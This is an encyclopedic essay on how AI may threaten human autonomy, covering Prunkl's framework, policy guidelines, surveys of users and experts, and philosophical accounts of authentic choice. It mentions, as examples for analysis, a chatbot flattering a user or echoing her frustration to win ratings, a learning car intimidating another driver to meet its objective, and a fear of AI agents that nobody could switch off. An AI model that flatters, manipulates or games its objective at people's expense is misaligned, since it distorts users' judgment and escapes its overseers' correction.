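# Human autonomy and AI: what is feared and how to judge the fears

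## Human autonomy and the kinds of AI said to threaten it

Human autonomy is a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are their own. Much of moral and political life depends on it. Without it, a patient's consent or a citizen's vote means little. Since about 2017, autonomy has become a standard item in guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the people who draft them worry that AI systems could weaken it.

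The worry that AI threatens human autonomy is hard to pin down. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should quit her job and describes her hours, her manager and her savings. The chatbot gives her a page of considerations and recommends leaving, and a week later she resigns. It is unclear whether her autonomy was at risk.

Suppose a woman resigns from her job after asking a chatbot whether she should leave. People who ask whether AI has undermined her autonomy may have quite different concerns in mind. The chatbot may have given her a wish that she would disown if she saw how she came by it, for instance because the company behind it trained it to go along with whatever mood a user brings. She may never have weighed the decision at all, or after a year of asking the chatbot, she may no longer be able to weigh such decisions alone. The concern may also be about her circumstances, since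 a decision to leave is worth little if the software that screens job applications rejects her everywhere. And some people will simply feel that a machine made a choice that was hers to make. One of these concerns can apply when the others do not. For example, she may have wanted to leave for years, thought hard and resigned for good reasons, and still be rejected by every employer's software.

### The parts of autonomy

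The philosopher Carina Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, sorts such worries under two headings, authenticity and agency. Authenticity, the internal dimension, means that the beliefs, values and motives a person acts on are her own and not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency, the external dimension, means that she can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options in the important matters of her life. Philosophers have long disputed what makes a value a person's own, but the division can be used without settling that dispute.

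The threats to authenticity that Prunkl lists include manipulation, false beliefs that spread because an algorithm favours conspiratorial content, and people gradually coming to want whatever a system keeps offering them. Agency suffers when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from health care, when AI makes mass surveillance cheap, or when a system overrides a person for her own good. Judging these two kinds of threat requires different evidence. An observer cannot tell from the woman's resignation alone whether the chatbot distorted her judgment, so Prunkl would have researchers ask users whether they endorse their decisions after critical reflection. To judge agency, somebody must first decide which freedoms and options are essential, which is partly a political decision.

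The abilities a person needs to make decisions at all do not fit neatly under either heading. Philosophers often count rational thought and self-control among the internal conditions of autonomy, while Prunkl's essay puts the loss of competence to make decisions under agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by treating competence as a third part. The report synthesises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and makes no policy recommendations. It was written under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts, and its advisory panel includes nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

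Bengio and colleagues define competence as understanding, planning and self-regulation. Their diagram links it to the other two parts, because a person needs these abilities both to endorse her reasons knowingly and to carry out her choices. If the woman cannot work out how many months her savings will last, she does not fully understand what she is choosing, and her plan may fail in the spring. The scheme closely resembles Prunkl's, but Prunkl is one of the report's two lead writers, so the resemblance does not show that separate groups of experts reached the same view. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no consensus definition of autonomy for dealings between humans and AI, and they count this among the reasons its effects are hard to measure.

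Self-Determination Theory, a strand of psychology, stresses the sense of ownership people have over their actions. Psychologists can measure that sense with questionnaires, which makes it attractive for research. But it is not the same as autonomy, because a shopper whom an advertiser has skillfully steered may still feel entirely in charge.

AI can also strengthen one part of autonomy while weakening another. A chatbot that explains notice periods and unemployment benefits to the woman adds to her competence, but if it also flatters her, it may distort her motives in the same conversation. So there is often no single answer to whether AI raises or lowers autonomy, even for one user in one conversation. Groups can have autonomy too, since a town or a nation may be more or less able to form shared goals and act on them. Some of the largest fears about AI concern this collective autonomy.

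### Machine autonomy

Engineers use "autonomous" in a different sense, for a system that operates without human control or supervision, and some add that it must learn from experience. A robot that vacuums a flat while its owner is at work has a modest amount of machine autonomy, though it has no values to be true to. Machine autonomy is worth having only so far as it helps with the task, whereas many moral and political institutions rest on human autonomy.

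Because "autonomy" is used for both humans and machines, people may think there is a fixed amount of it to divide, so that whatever machines gain, people lose. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, Prunkl finds versions of this idea in the literature. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls warned in 2019 that the growth of artificial autonomy "may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy", and roboticists writing about self-driving vehicles in 1997 had already described a "transfer" from humans to machines.

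Prunkl answers with an example that doesn't involve AI. Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him, "Choose what you want". John now has wide discretion over Sarah's dinner, but she has handed over a task and hardly given up her autonomy, since she chose to ask him and doesn't have to eat what he buys. Prunkl argues that the same holds when the helper is an AI system, as long as the person delegates voluntarily and knows what she is agreeing to.

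A system with almost no machine autonomy can also limit human autonomy. For example, a clerk may work through a simple credit-scoring formula by hand, but an applicant who is refused a mortgage because of it still loses an important option. How independently a system runs is therefore a poor guide to how it affects people.

Prunkl denies only that there is an *inherent* trade-off between the two kinds of autonomy, and grants that particular autonomous systems can do harm. The conclusion also depends heavily on the words "voluntarily" and "knows". Prunkl considers the possibility that Sarah may have had no time and no choice but to ask for help, and replies that dependence alone cannot be the problem, since everyone depends on other people and on things like electricity. What matters, on this view, is whether the dependence is legitimate. That seems right, but people disagree about which kinds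 of dependence on an AI company would count as legitimate.

### The systems in question

Five kinds of system come up again and again in the debate. They affect people by different routes.

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees. They use data about past behaviour to predict how she would rate or respond to each item, then show her the highest-ranked ones. Large social media platforms and online shops rely on them, and nobody could navigate so much material without some kind of filter. Although a single recommended song is harmless, ten years of these selections may shape a listener's taste, and she rarely learns what the system left out.

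Chatbots such as ChatGPT generate replies to whatever a user types. People use them for writing, tutoring, solving problems and finding information, and some ask for advice on private matters, like the woman with the job. Unlike a list of recommended videos, a chatbot can give reasons and answer her objections. This makes it more useful to a person who wants to think, but it may also make it more persuasive to someone who doesn't.

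Companion apps are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, often in the role of a friend or romantic partner. Some have tens of millions of active users. The line between companion apps and ordinary chatbots is not sharp. According to Bengio and colleagues, people sometimes form a relationship with an ordinary chatbot they opened to get work done.

Decision-support tools give a score, warning or recommendation to a person making a decision, such as a doctor looking for tumours or a bank officer judging a loan application. They can affect the autonomy of both the person deciding and the person the decision is about. The bank officer may stop using her own judgment, and the applicant has to live with the result. A measure that protects one of them may not protect the other.

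AI agents pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. They use software tools, create files, take actions on the web and pass subtasks to other agents. An agent could do more than advise the woman about her job. If she let it, it could write and send her resignation letter and start applying for new positions. Machine autonomy is greatest in these systems, and the people who give them tasks may not see each step.

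These are roles more than separate products, and one app can fill several. A chatbot that keeps someone company may also recommend a purchase and then, acting as an agent, make it.

### Tools and sources of influence

If an AI system weakens someone's autonomy, it still matters where the influence came from. Prunkl distinguishes AI as a tool, which a person or institution uses to pursue an end they chose, from AI as an agent, where the system itself arrives at the harmful means. "AI as the source of the influence" is a clearer term for the second case, because "AI agent" is also a product name and a recommender system can equally be an agent in Prunkl's sense.

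Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, published in 2014, is an example of people using software as a tool. The researchers adjusted which of their friends' posts users saw, showing some users more positive posts and others more negative ones. The users' own posts then shifted in the same direction. They did not know about the experiment. Software made it possible on a huge scale, but people chose its aim and method.

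Prunkl illustrates AI as the source of the threat with a hypothetical case from El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017). Two self-driving cars travel one behind the other on a country lane too narrow for overtaking. Each car's objective is to reach its destination safely and as quickly as possible, and its passenger can apply the brakes. Adam, in the front car, is anxious and brakes often, which delays Beatrix in the car behind. But when Beatrix's car comes very close, Adam doesn't brake, for fear of being hit from behind. If Beatrix's car learns by reinforcement, in which a system tries out actions and receives a reward for good results, it may learn to drive right up to Adam's bumper because that shortens the trip.

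Nobody told the car to intimidate Adam, and Beatrix may not have noticed that it did. Adam can still brake and has every right to, but he no longer dares, so he has lost agency even though nobody has taken control away from him. The case is invented and shows only that such an outcome is possible, but its mechanism is general: an objective leaves out someone's interests, and a system that learns by trial and error finds a way to advance the objective at that person's expense.

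Real systems often fall between these two kinds. The journalist Jack Nicas reported in 2018 that YouTube's recommendations led viewers towards more and more extreme videos. The company wanted to show relevant videos but could not measure relevance directly, so it used watch time as a substitute. By this account, the programmers never asked for conspiracy theories; the algorithm promoted them because they kept people watching. But the company tolerated the result and earned money from the extra viewing, so the algorithm was also a tool of its business.

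The remedy depends on which kind of threat is involved. When someone uses AI as a tool, rules about who may use it and for what purpose can help. When the system finds the harmful means itself, those rules are not enough, and developers also have to change how they train and test it. If a recruitment agency had paid for the woman's chatbot to favour quitting, that would be a case of the first kind. If the chatbot had learned to echo her frustration because users gave higher ratings to replies that agreed with them, that would be closer to the second. Somebody would still be responsible in the second case, because somebody chose to train the chatbot on those ratings.

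### What policy texts mean by protecting autonomy

AI guidelines treat autonomy as worth protecting, but their requirements differ a good deal. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group that the Commission appointed, lists respect for human autonomy as the first of four ethical principles. Under that principle, it rejects unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation by AI systems. Its practical requirements include a different idea, "human agency and oversight", which includes keeping a human "in the loop" to approve a system's actions before it takes them. The person in the loop is often not the person whom the system affects. For example, a bank can have an employee carefully check every automated refusal and still give the applicants no say.

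*The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018 after workshops with over 500 citizens, experts and other participants, asks for more than systems that do no damage. Its second principle is that AI should increase people's control over their lives and their surroundings. It says developers must not impose a way of life on people through surveillance or incentives, or create dependence by capturing attention or imitating human traits in ways that could confuse people about what they are dealing with. The declaration also addresses competence, calling for education in digital skills and critical thinking.

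The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which grew out of a conference of AI researchers and others, include a principle of "Human Control", under which people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, in pursuit of goals that people have set. The principles use the word "autonomous" only for machines and weapons. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, written for the institute, Conn (2017) notes that most people let a map application pick the route and asks whether they would let the car pick the destination. The principle leaves open who the "humans" are. Prunkl points out that the word could refer to users, operators, citizens or everybody, and that designers and governments would have to do very different things under each reading.

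Three people could each use one of these texts to assess the woman's conversation with the chatbot, and agree on every fact. The person using the Asilomar principles would find nothing wrong, because she chose to ask and made the decision herself. The person using the European guidelines would ask whether the chatbot deceived or manipulated her. The person using the Montréal text would ask whether she now has more control over her life or has merely started to ask a chatbot about everything. If all three reported their findings as verdicts on "autonomy", they would seem to contradict one another even though they had examined different things.

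The same confusion can produce a policy that addresses the wrong problem. Prunkl contrasts protecting users from fraudulent manipulation online with a passenger's authority over a driverless car. These need different measures, since a ban on manipulative advertising gives the passenger no way to stop the car.

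## How the public, experts and institutions describe the threat

People who warn that AI threatens autonomy usually have a particular victim in mind. Some think of a voter targeted by a propaganda campaign for months, a student who can no longer write an essay alone, or an official who approves every recommendation a computer makes. Others think of a lonely man attached to a chatbot, a woman whose employer records every keystroke, or humanity as a whole, alive and perhaps comfortable but no longer in charge. These victims lose different parts of their autonomy, and different groups worry about them.

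Two large studies help show who worries about what. Anthropic interviewed users of its chatbot Claude for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) polled 272 specialists in AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

### Six descriptions of the threat

A manipulated citizen loses authenticity because somebody else has shaped the beliefs she votes on. Policy drafters, such as the European Commission's expert group, and risk specialists often start with this threat. Of the risk specialists Saeri and colleagues polled, 22.1% put large-scale disinformation and influence among their three greatest concerns. One warned that companies or foreign states could run chatbots that make people fall in love and then sway their views.

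Teachers and students worry more that users will stop thinking and lose competence. A lawyer in Israel who reviews contracts with AI asked in an interview with Anthropic, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen such a decline, presumably in their students.

Many guidelines demand human oversight because an official may simply approve whatever the software proposes. Like the bank officer who stops using her own judgment, she may lose competence. If she signs every refusal, the applicant loses agency, because nobody with the power to change the result has considered the applicant's situation. One specialist in the poll described this kind of reliance as silent, self-reinforcing and very hard to reverse once institutions have built it in.

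Most accounts of lonely people attached to chatbots come from users. A graduate student told Anthropic's interviewer that they had confided things to Claude they couldn't tell their partner, and that it felt like "an emotional affair". Someone who simply enjoys such conversations may have lost nothing, but someone who wants to stop and can't has lost self-control, which is part of competence.

Surveillance threatens agency because a person who knows that her employer or the state is watching may stay away from a meeting she is allowed to attend. Western Europeans (17%) raised surveillance and privacy more often than other users, and East Asians (7%) raised them least often. A worker in the Netherlands feared a world in which everything becomes "smart in a way that slightly works against me".

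The fear that humanity will lose its influence and collective autonomy comes mainly from researchers who study the long-term risks of AI. Some argue that people will lose influence over economies and states once these no longer need human work or consent. Critics reply that such fears about the distant future distract from present harms. In the specialists' poll, one participant imagined society depending so heavily on millions of AI agents that nobody could switch them off.

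In the interviews, 11.7% of users made the opposite complaint, that AI is too restricted, for instance because it filters content paternalistically. They are also worried about autonomy, because they think a company is making decisions that adults should make for themselves. They may resent a safeguard that protects lonely users.

### Users of chatbots

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. The 80,508 people who took part came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they would most like AI to do for them, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or their values. Participants answered in their own words, and Claude then sorted the answers into categories. One interview could fall under several categories.

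"Autonomy and agency" came up in 21.9% of the interviews. Only unreliability (26.7%) and jobs and the economy (22.3%) were more common. Cognitive atrophy, the loss of skill or critical thinking through reliance on AI, came fourth at 16.3%. Many people raised more than one concern, so adding the shares for autonomy and atrophy could count some people twice.

The table matches each description of the threat with the closest category in the interviews.

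| Description | Part of autonomy | Closest category | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated citizen | Authenticity | Misinformation | 13.6% |
| User who stops thinking | Competence | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| Official who only approves | Competence of the official, agency of the people affected | Autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Lonely user | Competence, sometimes authenticity | Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% |
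| Person under surveillance | Agency | Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Humanity without influence | Collective autonomy | Existential risk | 6.7% |

The match is loose, especially for "autonomy and agency". That category covers AI that makes decisions without oversight, people who become passive, and people who have to use AI against their will. A passive user still has choices but doesn't use them, unlike an employee whose manager forces her to use a chatbot. Anthropic also included a student in Japan whose worry was about authenticity, and who said of the interview, "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

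The same people often expressed both hope and fear. Anthropic paired five benefits with five related harms and recorded which interviewees mentioned each anywhere in the interview. People who valued emotional support from AI were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. In another pair, 33% of users mentioned benefits for learning and 17% mentioned cognitive atrophy. Of those who mentioned the learning benefits, 91% had experienced them in some way, while 46% of those who feared atrophy had seen it in themselves or others.

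Tradespeople were an exception, with 45% saying AI had helped them learn and only 4% reporting witnessing atrophy. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people learn because they want to, and that people are more likely to use it as a shortcut in schools and universities. This is plausible, but nobody tested what the tradespeople had learned.

The design of the interview may have produced some of these pairs, since someone who has just described a hope and is then asked what would go against it will naturally name its downside. Anthropic replies that this effect should be about equal for all five pairs, whereas the harm was between 1.6 and 3.0 times as common among people who mentioned the benefit, depending on the pair. That is a fair reply about the differences between pairs, but the questions could still have raised all five figures somewhat.

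The larger problem is that all the participants liked Claude enough to keep using it and had time for an interview. The interviews left out people who had never tried a chatbot and people who had given one up because it was taking over their lives. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its own model asked the questions and sorted the answers.

For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts, written between 2023 and 2025, from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. They used language models to help identify themes and assign each post a main theme, and another model to estimate the emotions in each post.

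Trouble with self-regulation, such as addiction, relapse and attempts to cope, was the most common subject, at about 39% of the posts in Zhu and colleagues' breakdown. The breakdown seems to cover only about half of the collection. Another 14% fall under "autonomy and sense of control", a label they use mostly for posts about AI systems that escape human control, with a few about privacy. They count posts by people who cannot stop chatting under self-regulation, although those people have also lost control.

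Fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk, even though posts about compulsive use were more common. People on these forums seem to be most afraid of things that have not yet happened to them. The percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general, because people come to these forums when they are already worried, and the mix of topics depends on how many posts came from each forum.

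*AI-Mediated Self*, a 2026 review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, divides the subject differently again, separating risks to "agency/autonomy" from risks to "identity/authorship". The Japanese student's remark could go under either. Any count of how often people or papers mention autonomy therefore depends partly on how somebody chose to label what they said.

### The American public

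Only a representative sample can show how common a worry is in a whole population. Anthropic (2026) used one for its survey, the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States in November and December 2025, and weighted their answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity. The respondents belonged to an online panel, so people who rarely use the internet are missing.

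Respondents rated how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64% of them at least somewhat. "Cognitive dependency", where people become unable to think for themselves, came second at 56%, ahead of misinformation at 52%.

Claude users raised the concern about losing the ability to think themselves, while respondents to the survey of the American public only had to recognise it on a list, and "somewhat worried" was enough to count. The more than threefold gap between the results is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the two groups' worry differs.

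YouGov also asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future.

This conclusion is probably right, but the question is a weak test of it. People who never use AI at work were more likely to be worried (62%) than those who use it there every day (46%), and someone who doesn't use AI won't miss it. Disruption is also different from being unable to think. An accountant who would hate to lose her spreadsheets may still understand the accounts well, and a student who has never learned to build an argument might not mind losing his chatbot during the holidays.

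The calm of frequent users is also hard to interpret. They may have learned from experience that the danger is small, or they may have been optimistic about technology before they started using AI. Some may also have lost abilities without noticing.

### Specialists in AI risk

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Their 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They assessed 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy".

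The definition of that risk covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control and autonomy. It also includes the possibility that people will come to feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled". The definition therefore combines a practice, a feeling and a loss of ability, which don't always occur together. Prunkl's busy shopper Sarah delegated without losing much autonomy, and a skilfully manipulated person may not feel disempowered.

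The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the following five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than 100 billion dollars. The expected severity is the average of the levels, weighted by these points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, assigning 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points to levels 1 to 5 gives an expected severity of 2.55.

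The five risks rated most severe, with scores between 3.44 and 3.49, were dangerous AI capabilities, races between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Loss of agency and autonomy was not among them, nor was it in the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. They still gave it and each of the other 23 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take pragmatic countermeasures.

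However, the experts may not consider autonomy a minor matter. The scale they used to judge severity covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, but it leaves out the loss of skills and of control over one's own choices. An expert who thought AI would leave millions of people unable to make up their minds would have had to rate that harm by its consequences, such as deaths, financial losses or damage to institutions.

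A related risk suggests that this mattered. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence and misplaced trust, ranked 20th for severity but 8th when experts named their main concerns. Saeri and colleagues mention the limits of the scale as one possible reason for the difference. Another is that every expert could name any risk as a concern, even one outside their field.

Threats to autonomy are also spread over several of the 24 risks. Disinformation, surveillance and targeted manipulation are listed separately, and the definition of false information includes its potential to undermine users' autonomy. The rating for "loss of human agency and autonomy" therefore hardly reflects the autonomy people lose through manipulation and surveillance.

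Experts who rated that risk did not all have the same thing in mind either. One gave it a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, mainly because humanity could slowly lose influence. Another gave a 10% chance of severe harm and pointed to suicides among people who use AI as a companion or therapist. An average of these numbers combines estimates of quite different events.

The participants were specialists in AI risk, and about 79% came from Europe or North America. People who choose that field, or volunteer for a survey about it, may be more worried than other experts. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. The 5% is best read as a sign that these experts take the risk seriously.

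In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI each year. The panel published its first report in July 2026. Much like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel's reports are meant to assess existing evidence without prescribing policy, and they are not polls of what experts believe.

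### Large companies

Large companies hardly mention the subject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and from another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They looked for any statement recognising one of the same 24 risks, even if the company didn't say what it was doing about it. A language model marked the relevant passages and human reviewers checked the results.

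Four of the 100 largest companies, all in the information sector, acknowledged the loss of human agency, while 41 acknowledged discrimination and 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. None of the smaller companies in the sample mentioned loss of agency, so the estimate for the top 1,000 is only 0.4% (95% confidence interval up to 3.1%). Even in sectors that the experts judged extremely vulnerable to this risk, only 10% of the largest companies acknowledged it.

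A company may know about the risk and take it seriously without reporting it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies mostly report what could hurt their own finances. Discrimination can lead to a lawsuit, but a customer who gradually stops thinking for herself costs the company nothing and may even buy more. The sample includes only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, so the review offers little evidence about the firms whose chatbots people discuss most.

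### Concern and danger

How threatening people find AI depends partly on the words used to describe it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants in total. Participants read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

Reading about an autonomous AI made people see AI in general as more threatening, and did so more than reading about a sentient AI. The sentient description did more to make people attribute a mind to the AI and give AI moral consideration. Although the autonomous description made people feel more threatened, it had no effect on the policies they supported.

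The participants were reacting to machine autonomy, and Pauketat and colleagues measured a general sense of threat, not fear for human autonomy in particular. Still, the experiment matters for every survey on the subject, because a few words changed how threatened people felt while the danger stayed the same. If a company renames its "assistant" an "autonomous agent", people may well become more afraid of it even though the software is the same.

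The form of a question can also affect the answers people give. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48% of American adults agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction. Only 6.7% of the Claude users interviewed brought up existential risk. The two groups differ in many ways, but it is also much easier to agree with a frightening statement than to think of it unprompted.

Surveys measure concern about a threat, not the danger itself. People may fear something that never happens or overlook something that is already happening to them. Manipulation is the clearest example of a harm people overlook, because it often works best on those who don't notice it, and they will not report it to a pollster.

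Public concern still matters for policy because it shows what people value and what they are willing to accept. Governments have reason to heed Anthropic's finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But concern, however widespread, can't establish that chatbots make students worse at writing. Testing that requires taking the chatbots away and assessing what the students write.

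## What makes a choice a person's own

Other people, including parents, teachers, friends and advertisers, influence almost everything a person wants. If outside influence were enough to make a choice someone else's, nobody would ever have made a choice of their own. Philosophers who write about autonomy therefore try to say which influences are compatible with a choice being a person's own. Some look at how a person's desires fit together, some at how those desires formed, and others at the person's circumstances.

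Four versions of the story about the woman who asked a chatbot whether to quit her job can help test what makes a choice a person's own. She resigns in all of them. In the first, she argues with the chatbot's reasons, checks them against her savings and decides that it is right. In the second, the chatbot flatters her by saying that she is far too gifted for her office and that her manager resents her for it, which it would tell almost anyone who complained about a manager. In the third, without her knowledge, the company behind the chatbot has tuned it to favour quitting because a recruitment agency pays for new applicants. In the fourth, she has spent a year asking the chatbot about everything, from what to cook to whether to ring her sister, and she follows its advice here too.

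### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Much of the modern debate starts from Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as leave a job, a first-order desire. People can also want to have a desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take it. The more important cases are those in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he calls the desire that moves her to act her will.

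In Frankfurt's view, a person acts of her own free will if she does what she wants to do, does it because she wants to, and is moved by that desire because it is the one she wants to be moved by. This can be true even if she could not have done anything else. Later philosophers adopted this idea about free will as an account of autonomy.

Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict fights his craving and loses, so he acts on a desire he does not want to act on. The willing addict is just as addicted but delighted to be, and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The wanton never considers which of his desires he wants to act on, though he may still reason very well about how to get the drug.

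The woman who asks the chatbot about everything could resemble any of Frankfurt's three addicts. She may have resolved to decide for herself and keep opening the app anyway. She may be glad to have handed over her decisions, in which case handing them over is her own choice, just as taking the drug is the willing addict's. Or she may never have considered whether she wants a chatbot to make her decisions, which makes her a wanton in this respect, even if she words her questions cleverly. On Frankfurt's account, then, relying heavily on a chatbot may or may not be a person's own choice, which seems right.

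Watson attacked the account in a 1975 essay. If the woman wants her wish to leave to be the one that moves her, that is just one more desire, and she might care as little about it as the wanton cares about his craving. If a third desire has to back the second, a fourth has to back the third, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection. He wrote that when somebody commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson thought this reply was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, rather than the ranking of desires, makes a desire a person's own.

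Watson himself proposes that people usually ask what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. He ties free action to a person's values, meaning the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as those of a good and defensible life. This fits the woman better, since she asked whether to leave the job, not whether she wanted to want to leave it. But it keeps the central idea that a choice is hers if she endorses it.

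Somebody else may have arranged for a person to endorse her desires, which is a problem for the view that endorsement makes them her own. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson gives the example of the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to want the lives it gives them. They may well want to be moved by the desires that move them, and Watson admits that the problem affects his own account too. Natalie Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version in which a hypnotist implants both the desire and the endorsement of it.

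Frankfurt accepts the consequence, at least for responsibility. In a note to his essay, he supposes that someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He says both may then be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, much as two people who flick separate switches for the same lamp at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light. This is plausible, since the woman can't excuse herself to the colleagues who now have to do her work by blaming the chatbot. But people can be responsible for acting on a wish that somebody else planted in them, so their responsibility doesn't show that the wish was their own.

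### How she came to want it

Frankfurt looked at the structure of a person's desires when she acts. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts his approach with the procedural one of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, who think it matters how a person came to endorse what she wants.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values. He also requires procedural independence, which means that outside influences such as hypnosis and manipulation must not subvert the reflection itself. A hypnotist's victim who endorses her desire still fails this condition.

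Dworkin also treats autonomy as a feature of a person over time, while freedom concerns particular acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who cannot control their smoking but may be autonomous in general. The woman who asks about everything raises the opposite worry. None of her questions is a problem by itself, but together they may leave her with little practice in making up her mind. She still meets Dworkin's definition if she can reflect critically when she tries.

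Procedural independence settles the case of the hypnotist but is hard to apply to the flattering chatbot. A friend might have used the same words to tell the woman that she was too gifted for her office, and most people would call that encouragement. Dworkin needs a way to distinguish influences that subvert reflection from those that help it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman proposes considering how the person would react if she understood what had happened to her.

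Christman states his conditions for what he calls "basic organizing values and commitments", not for single acts. In the woman's case, this might be a new conviction that work must make full use of her talents. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the five conditions in full. In plainer words, she is autonomous with respect to this conviction if:

1. she has the social, bodily, emotional and intellectual competence to form effective intentions based on it;
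2. she has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
3. supposing she did reflect on it, at length, in a variety of conditions and in the light of how she came to hold it,
4. she would not be alienated from it, which means she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life;
5. and nothing would distort this reflection.

The third condition concerns how she would respond if she reflected, even if she never does. Christman asks only that she not be alienated, because he thinks wholehearted endorsement is too much to demand of people, most of whom live with some inner conflict.

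Suppose a friend tells the flattered woman, when she is calm, that the chatbot praises everybody this way. She may say that she had wanted to leave for years, or she may feel foolish and reject the idea that office work is beneath her. On Christman's account, the conviction was her own in the first case but not in the second. The same applies to the woman whose chatbot was tuned, once she hears about the recruitment agency. Two women could therefore read the same words and make the same decision, yet differ in autonomy.

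Critics find the account too permissive. Quante points out that "alienation" can mean anything from a lack of full endorsement to a vehement rejection that causes severe inner conflict. If only vehement rejection counts, people pass the test easily, but if milder kinds count too, the test becomes as demanding as the accounts Christman wanted to replace. A review of *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that reflection that never takes place is not enough to make a person autonomous.

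Christman can reply that a stricter standard would disqualify many ordinary decisions, and that other people might then feel entitled to overrule them. Quante shares this concern and proposes building into the theory a rule that people count as autonomous by default until somebody gives a reason to doubt it. This is a good rule for the woman with the job. Her friends shouldn't assume that the chatbot made the decision just because she consulted it, but the recruitment agency's payments would be a reason to ask whether the decision was her own.

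Paul Benson raises a more serious objection. Some influences shape a person so deeply that she would approve of them even if she knew all about them. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well at university and has many friends, yet regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her hair and her body. She learned early to believe that her worth depends on her appearance. If she reviewed how she came to believe this, she would probably still hold that belief while doing so, and find nothing to object to.

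### The fox and the feed

The student's wishes could have been shaped without manipulation, because people also adjust their wishes to what they can get. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. In Jon Elster's example, from *Sour Grapes* (1983), the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster distinguishes this from learning because it is a "blind psychic process" that spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. Someone who deliberately teaches herself to stop longing for a house she can't afford is different because she knows what she is doing and why.

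Other writers use the term more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martha Nussbaum applies it to preferences that come from lifelong habit. For example, Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband beat her, thought the abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Many philosophers consider such preferences a clear case of lost autonomy.

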